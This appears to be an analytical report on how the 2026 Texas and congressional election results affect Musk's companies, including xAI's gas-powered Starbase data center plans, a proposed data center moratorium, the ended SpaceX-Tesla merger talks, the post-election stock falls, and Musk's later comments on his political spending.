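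The $24 billion project could become much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* describes a 10-gigawatt site, about ten times the capacity in Memphis, that was due to come up for local approval in December. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas* reports plans for fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Together, the turbines and fuel cells would supply about half of the site's 10 gigawatts.

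The $24 billion also falls short of the full cost. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that one gigawatt of AI data center capacity cost $50 billion to $60 billion, mostly for equipment. The $24 billion therefore probably covers only a first stage or leaves out most of the chips.

SpaceX is unlikely to face local resistance to its data center project in Starbase. Starbase became a city in 2025 after a vote in which most voters worked for SpaceX. *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center project in Starbase* (Garcia, 2026) reported that the city scheduled a hearing on a possible tax abatement for the project. Officials with close ties to the company will therefore decide how much tax it pays the city.

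### What Hinojosa can do without the legislature

Hinojosa wants to stop "any new permits" for data centers until the legislature passes new protections. She wants developers to hire union labor and prove that households won't pay more for power or water. She would also ban nondisclosure agreements, end subsidies and let communities decide whether and how data centers are built there.

Hinojosa can replace Abbott's instructions to state agencies on her first day, and she can choose which members chair the environmental and utility commissions. But Texas governors share power with these commissions, whose members serve six-year terms. Abbott has been governor since 2015, so he appointed all their current members. She can nominate new members only as seats open, and the state Senate has to confirm them.

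A moratorium could also be challenged in court. Texas law requires the environmental commission to grant an air permit within a reasonable time to a plant that meets its standards. Abbott could defend his pause as a short wait for an audit. A pause that lasts until the legislature acts would be harder to defend, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would have good reason to sue.

The moratorium would not revoke permits that SpaceX already has, so the 35 turbines are probably safe. Later stages at Starbase may need new approvals, which give Hinojosa her best chance to influence the project.

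### What needs the legislature

The legislature meets on January 12, a week before Hinojosa takes office. Republicans had controlled both chambers since 2003, and only about half of the 31 Senate seats were up for election in November, so she will probably need Republican votes in the Senate. Vikki Goodwin, a Democrat, will preside there as lieutenant governor, but senators write the rules that give the post most of its power.

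Hinojosa's best prospect is ending the sales tax exemption. Mesa reports that 23 senators support a repeal bill, including Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Finance Committee. Most bills from the spring session would take effect on September 1, 2027. A bill can take effect immediately if two thirds of the members in each chamber vote for it, and 23 votes are enough for that in the Senate.

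If repeal meant SpaceX could no longer use the exemption, the 6.25% state sales tax would add $625 million to the cost of every $10 billion of eligible equipment. That would make Starbase more expensive but probably wouldn't stop it.

The other protections may be harder to pass, because Republicans who dislike subsidies won't necessarily want to require union labor. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought Abbott's late permits would push Democrats to demand a firmer stand from Hinojosa and make a quick deal with developers less likely.

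### The chip plant and other possible sites

On August 6, in the middle of his campaign, Abbott announced that SpaceX would build a chip plant in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. *Gov. Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion in Grimes County* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports an investment of more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 new jobs. Tesla is a partner in the plant, called Terafab. Terafab is supposed to make AI chips for Tesla's robots and driverless cars and for data centers in space, according to *SpaceX and Tesla choose Texas for AI chip manufacturing plant* (Stimson, 2026).

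Musk says the chip factory will be the largest building in the world, at 100 million square feet. The announced budget of $16.8 billion would come to $168 per square foot, far too little for a chip factory and its machines. Either the budget covers only a first stage or the building will be much smaller.

Hinojosa's moratorium, as she has described it, covers data centers and would not apply to a chip plant. She also has less reason to oppose this project, whose promised jobs amount to one for every $5.6 million invested. A large data center can qualify for the state tax exemption under the 2015 law with a $500 million investment and 40 jobs, or one job for every $12.5 million.

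xAI has considered other sites in Texas as well. By July it had looked at several places for a data center that could match or exceed its Memphis capacity, and at converting existing warehouses, Bickerton wrote, citing The Information. Tesla already runs a large data center at its Austin factory. Any new xAI site without permits by January 19 would be much more exposed to a moratorium than Starbase.

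### Abbott's correspondence with Musk

Hinojosa's lawsuit over Abbott's communications with Musk concerns 1,374 pages, most of them heavily redacted. The 15th Court of Appeals, which opened in 2024 with justices Abbott had appointed, put her October victory on hold.

The dispute may become moot in January, when Hinojosa takes over the office she is suing. She could then drop the office's opposition to the request and release whatever the law allows. Abbott's records may go to the state archives when he leaves, and some redactions could protect business secrets that SpaceX would go to court to keep private. The pages could show whether Musk asked for help with land, permits or tax breaks.

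### Starlink's broadband grants

Nathan Johnson, the incoming attorney general, has promised to scrutinize state broadband grants to Starlink, Basu reported. Such grants pay companies to bring internet service to places that lack it. Johnson has not opened an investigation or publicly accused the company of breaking the law.

His office can demand documents and sue to recover money that a company obtained by fraud. Democrats also won the state comptroller's office, which runs the broadband program, so Johnson should get the records more easily than he would have under a Republican. SpaceX can argue that satellites are often the cheapest way to reach remote ranches, where laying cable to a single house can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Losing these grants would affect xAI only indirectly, through Starlink's profits.

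### The case for a deal

Musk's companies bring Texas construction work, factory jobs and property taxes, and Hinojosa has been careful not to seem hostile to them. "It is not that I hate data centers," she told CNN after the election, but she objected to how they were "taking advantage of Texas". On Fox News she said she looked forward to working with Musk as long as it benefited Texans.

Musk responded to reports about his exposure in Texas by posting about how SpaceX and Tesla had prospered there and about taxes and regulation in California. He moved his companies' headquarters to Texas and could threaten to move them again, but the threat would be weak for a while because a rocket launch site and a car factory are hard to move, and many other places have also turned against data centers.

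The size of the benefit depends on the terms. A data center that gets tax relief from both the city and the state may pay little tax for years, while its neighbors bear the noise and pollution from the first day. That is a reason to make SpaceX pay more, but not necessarily to keep it out.

### Data centers in orbit

After the local votes, Musk joked on X, "Data centers in space looking pretty appealing right now." A satellite in the right orbit gets sunlight almost all the time, needs no land or water, and isn't subject to local votes.

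SpaceX says the first satellites in its planned network, Starmind, will launch in 2028 at the earliest. Other companies have flown a few AI chips in space and shown that they can work there, but nobody has run anything close to the size of Colossus in space.

The main difficulty with data centers in orbit is scale. Sunlight there delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, so panels that turned a quarter of it into electricity would have to cover nearly three square kilometers to supply one gigawatt. The satellites would also have to get rid of a gigawatt of heat. With no air or water to carry it away, they would have to radiate it, which at ordinary chip temperatures would take more than half a square kilometer of radiators. If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, a gigawatt would take 10,000 of them, roughly as many as Starlink had in orbit in early 2026.

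SpaceX is better placed than anyone else to launch that many satellites, but it would also have to replace them as they failed, since technicians can't easily swap a broken chip in orbit. Training a large model there is especially difficult because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly, and links between satellites are slower than cables inside one building. Answering users' questions is a more realistic first use because it takes far fewer chips at a time.

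Even the orbital plan needs a data center on the ground. EconoTimes reports that SpaceX intends to train an AI model for Starmind on the computers at Starbase. For at least the next few years, xAI will still depend on gas turbines and on the officials who issue permits for them.

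## How investors and Musk responded

SpaceX and Tesla lost about $456 billion in combined value in the two days after the election. Just over a quarter of the loss came on the first day, when the wider market rose, which suggests investors feared trouble for Musk's companies in particular. Both stocks rebounded on the third day. In December the two companies gave up on a merger because they could not agree on a price. Musk said he felt foolish about his political spending, but he did not promise to stop.

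### The week after the vote

| | Wednesday, November 4 | Thursday, November 5 | Friday, November 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | −3.8% | −9% | Rose |
| Tesla | −3.3% | −11% | Rose |
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | +1.6% | −4.4% | +0.3% |

*'The nail that sticks out gets hammered first'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Amazon gained 6.1% and Apple 5.3% on Wednesday. On Thursday investors sold shares in AI companies of all kinds. By that evening Tesla had lost $216 billion and SpaceX about $240 billion since the election, according to MarketWatch's *The 'Musk selloff' deepens* (2026).

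EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Lose 1.45% in Tuesday Morning Trading Snapshot* (2026) reported that SpaceX closed at $134.27 on Friday and $142.07 on Monday, November 9. The stock rose on Friday, so it must have closed below $134.27 on Thursday, when it was down about 13% from election day. Its loss since election day had therefore shrunk to 8% at most by Monday.

The recovery did not last. Early on November 27, SpaceX shares traded at $127.44, down from $145.23 in late October, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). They rose 6% when the market reopened that day after Thanksgiving. On December 4 they closed at about $132, slightly below the $135 investors paid in the June share sale, judging by the December 7 premarket price in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026).

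### How much of the fall was about Musk

Economists use an event study to separate the effect of one piece of news on a stock's price from everything else. They take a short period around the news, estimate how the stock would normally have moved given what the market did, and subtract that from the actual change. They check whether the remainder is larger than the stock's usual daily swings. The period has to be short because other news soon affects the price too. On the Friday after the election, for example, Musk announced that Tesla would stop making its Cybertruck pickup by mid-2027.

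The clearest result is from Wednesday, when SpaceX did 5.4 percentage points worse than the S&P 500 and Tesla did 4.9 points worse. General worry about AI doesn't explain the difference, because Amazon, one of the largest builders of data centers, rose sharply. Trouble in the car industry doesn't explain it either. Moadel (2026) reported in *SpaceX Declines 6%, Tesla Falls 5%* that General Motors was up 2% before the market opened, while Tesla was down 5%.

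The two companies lost about $125 billion in market value that day. They would have finished about $180 billion higher if they had risen with the index. SpaceX accounted for some $104 billion of that shortfall, 28 times what federal agencies paid it in 2025, so investors can't have been worried only about its existing contracts. They may have feared for its future growth or overreacted. Both stocks are also volatile. SpaceX rose 6% after Thanksgiving, more than it fell the day after the election.

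Thursday's losses are much weaker evidence about Musk. SpaceX fell about as much as the chipmaker Nvidia, which lost 9%, and much less than AMD and Micron, two other chipmakers that each lost about 17%. Nvidia lost $447 billion in value that day, nearly as much as Tesla and SpaceX lost together in two days. Tesla fell somewhat more than Nvidia, but it usually swings more than the market, so it would be expected to fall further in a crash.

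Trump blamed Thursday's crash on the Democratic victories. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) reports that investors did fear Democrats would slow data center construction. But they already knew most of the results on Wednesday, when the market rose. The election may have contributed to Thursday's losses, but it is hard to say how much.

Stock prices also respond only to surprises. Investors who expected Democrats to win the House had allowed for some investigations before the vote. The fall therefore measures how much worse the result was for Musk than they had expected, not the full effect of a Democratic Congress.

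### What the rebound implies

Keith Snyder, an analyst at CFRA Research, called the fall a "knee-jerk reaction". He told Osmonbekov that investors had overestimated what Democrats could do while Trump could veto their bills. Dan Ives of the investment firm Yorkville Ives told Mollman that investors were wrong to treat the result as the end of the AI boom.

The rebound fits this view, because Democrats had not withdrawn any of their threats by Friday. But other AI stocks rebounded too, with AMD regaining 11% and Nvidia 3%, so part of SpaceX's recovery was probably due to a general rise in AI stocks. Musk's companies faced new inquiries and lawsuits in November, but SpaceX's price also depends on its sales, its spending and investor sentiment, so the later slide doesn't prove that investors changed their minds about politics.

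The more lasting concern may be how much the companies depend on Musk. Jake Behan of the investment firm Direxion told MarketWatch that investors were "repricing the risks" of tying so much to a single individual. Investors have few ways to act on that concern at SpaceX, where Musk controls more than 80% of the votes. They can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money by issuing new ones.

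SpaceX's share price would have to fall much further before xAI had trouble paying for its data centers. The company was still worth $1.68 trillion after the two-day fall. It could raise about $31 billion, enough for a year of AI capital spending at the pace of early 2026, by issuing new shares equal to less than 2% of that value.

### The merger that analysts worried about

On October 20, two weeks before the election, Musk told investors that combining SpaceX and Tesla was "a good idea" and that both boards had formed committees to explore it. After the vote, several analysts said a merger would be harder. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told MarketWatch that a less friendly Congress made the path "messier" but would not automatically block a deal.

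Congress does not vote on mergers between companies. The main decisions belonged to others:

| Step | Who decides | Effect of the election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing on terms | Committees of directors at each company, without Musk | None directly |
| SpaceX shareholder vote | In effect Musk, who has most of the votes | None |
| Tesla shareholder vote | Holders of a majority of all shares | None directly |
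| Federal antitrust review | Justice Department or Federal Trade Commission | Little; Trump's appointees run both |
| Any transfer of Starlink's radio licenses | Federal Communications Commission | Little; it has a Republican majority |
| State antitrust suits | State attorneys general | A Democrat takes over in Texas |

Tesla's shareholders were the hardest to win over. Musk controls only about a fifth of Tesla's votes, and not voting would in effect count as a no. If his own shares counted, he would have needed yes votes from another 30% of all shares, out of the 80% held by others. If 70% of those other shares were voted, for example, about 54% of the votes cast would have had to be yes. Musk called this "quite a high hurdle".

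Democrats in Congress could have held hearings, subpoenaed documents about the deal and pressed the agencies to investigate longer. The Senate could also have refused to confirm Trump's nominees to those agencies. Snyder thought Democrats could "dramatically slow things down". Delay is a problem for companies that plan to pay in shares, because the companies' share prices can diverge while they wait. But Trump could have vetoed a law blocking the merger.

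Ives wrote that the Democratic victories in Texas gave the merger "a much tougher regulatory roadmap". The most plausible obstacle was an antitrust suit by the new attorney general. He would have had to show that the merger was likely to reduce competition, which is difficult when one company mostly sells cars and the other mostly sells launches and internet service.

### Why the merger talks ended

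The companies ended the talks on December 7. Tesla said in a filing that the committees could not agree on terms, "including among other things, with respect to valuation" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall*). Those "other things" could have included political worries, but the evidence that price was the main problem is stronger.

Ives wrote that a deal would have required a Tesla share price above $475. EconoTimes' *Tesla Closes at $343.69 After Losing $41.50 on Thursday* (2026) gives the price two days after the election, which implies that Tesla closed at about $398 on election day. If Ives was right, the price was already much too low for a deal before the votes were counted. He can be wrong, though, since he had expected the companies to merge by the end of the year.

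The election also barely changed Tesla's value relative to SpaceX's, which is what matters when one company buys the other with shares. Tesla was worth about 82% as much as SpaceX before the vote and about 81% two days later.

The merger helps explain why Tesla fell after the election, but not why SpaceX did. After Musk confirmed the talks in October, Tesla's shares rose nearly 14% and SpaceX's fell about 6%, probably because investors thought SpaceX would pay too much. News that made the merger less likely should therefore have helped SpaceX. When the talks ended, Tesla dropped more than 11%, while SpaceX rose as much as 3.5% before falling to about 2% down. Investors were selling AI stocks generally that day, according to *Wall Street Schluss* (2026), a German market report, so the merger news may not account for all of Tesla's fall.

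A merged company could have used Tesla's revenue to help cover xAI's losses. SpaceX will now have to fund xAI without it.

### A softer tone with Talarico

As the results came in, Musk joked about the defeat on X, writing "Guess my election-interfering space lasers didn't work this time" with a shrug emoji, NPR reported. He was apparently mocking the false claims, common after the 2024 election, that Starlink had changed votes.

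Two days later, Musk responded to praise from James Talarico, whom he had spent $212 million trying to defeat. Talarico had told NBC that he was a "big fan" of SpaceX and Tesla and had offered to work with Musk on technology in Texas. He also called Musk a "great business leader and entrepreneur", according to Basu. Musk, who had written in October that Talarico "hates Texas", replied, "Nice of him to say that."

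Both men had reasons to be friendly. Musk's companies employ many of the Texans whom Talarico will represent. Musk will have to deal with Talarico as a senator until January 2033, and he wrote his reply on the day SpaceX fell 9%. But Talarico did not say he would oppose investigations. Musk did not take back what he had written, and the next day he played down SpaceX's dependence on government contracts.

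### The DealBook interview

Musk gave his fullest account of the election on November 18, in a video appearance at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit. He told the columnist Andrew Ross Sorkin, "I feel pretty foolish about having spent so much money" (Commander, 2026, *Elon Musk Says "I’m not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses*). But he then suggested that Republicans might have done much worse without him.

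Musk also said, "I'm not MAGA." He explained that he wasn't sure what the term meant, but that he did not follow the Republican Party's policies blindly. In 2024 he had called himself "dark MAGA" (Sataua, 2026, *Elon Musk went from ‘dark MAGA’ to ‘not MAGA’*). But few people would admit to following a party blindly, and denying it did not amount to a break with Trump. Musk still has strong reasons not to break with him, because Trump's appointees award SpaceX's contracts.

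Musk called his views "ideologically quite moderate", but Sorkin questioned this, pointing to Musk's positions on immigration. Musk said he had given the money to prevent a Democratic "supermajority" in the White House, Senate and House. He said he didn't want a Republican one either, because he believed in checks and balances.

Musk's explanation doesn't fit his spending. A supermajority usually means something like 60 Senate seats, but he seems to have meant one party controlling the White House and both chambers of Congress. Republicans already had that control, and he spent half a billion dollars to preserve it. Democrats could not have won the White House in 2026, so their victory in Congress created the divided government he said he wanted. He may have been thinking of 2028, when Democrats could win the presidency and Congress together. But before the election he gave a much more partisan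 reason, warning that America would be "toast" if the "radical left" won.

### Whether he will give again

"Probably, if I could rewind the clock, I would have spent less money," Musk said at the summit, according to Porter. This remark did not commit him to spending less in the next election.

In May 2025, Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending, which was firmer than his 2026 statement but left room for exceptions. He was giving money again by that summer and eventually gave far more than in 2024. His 2026 statement is therefore weak evidence of what he will do in 2028.

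The cost of donating is unlikely to stop Musk from giving more. Forbes estimated his wealth at $789.5 billion after the two-day fall in share prices, so his net donations came to about 0.06% of it. For a household worth $200,000, the same share would be about $125. Bloomberg estimated that he lost about $113 billion on his shares in those two days, more than 200 times what he gave. If he believes his politics caused that fall, fear of another might restrain him more than the cost of donating.

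He also has more at stake in 2028 than he had in 2026, because the next president's Justice Department could prosecute him over DOGE. And donors can gain influence even when their candidates lose. In *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026), an expert on political spending says "It's not just about who wins," because donations also affect which issues politicians talk about.

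Musk took back $20 million that America PAC could have saved for the next campaign, which may be a sign of caution. The first useful evidence should come on July 31, 2027, when super PACs that file twice a year must report what they received in the first half of the year.
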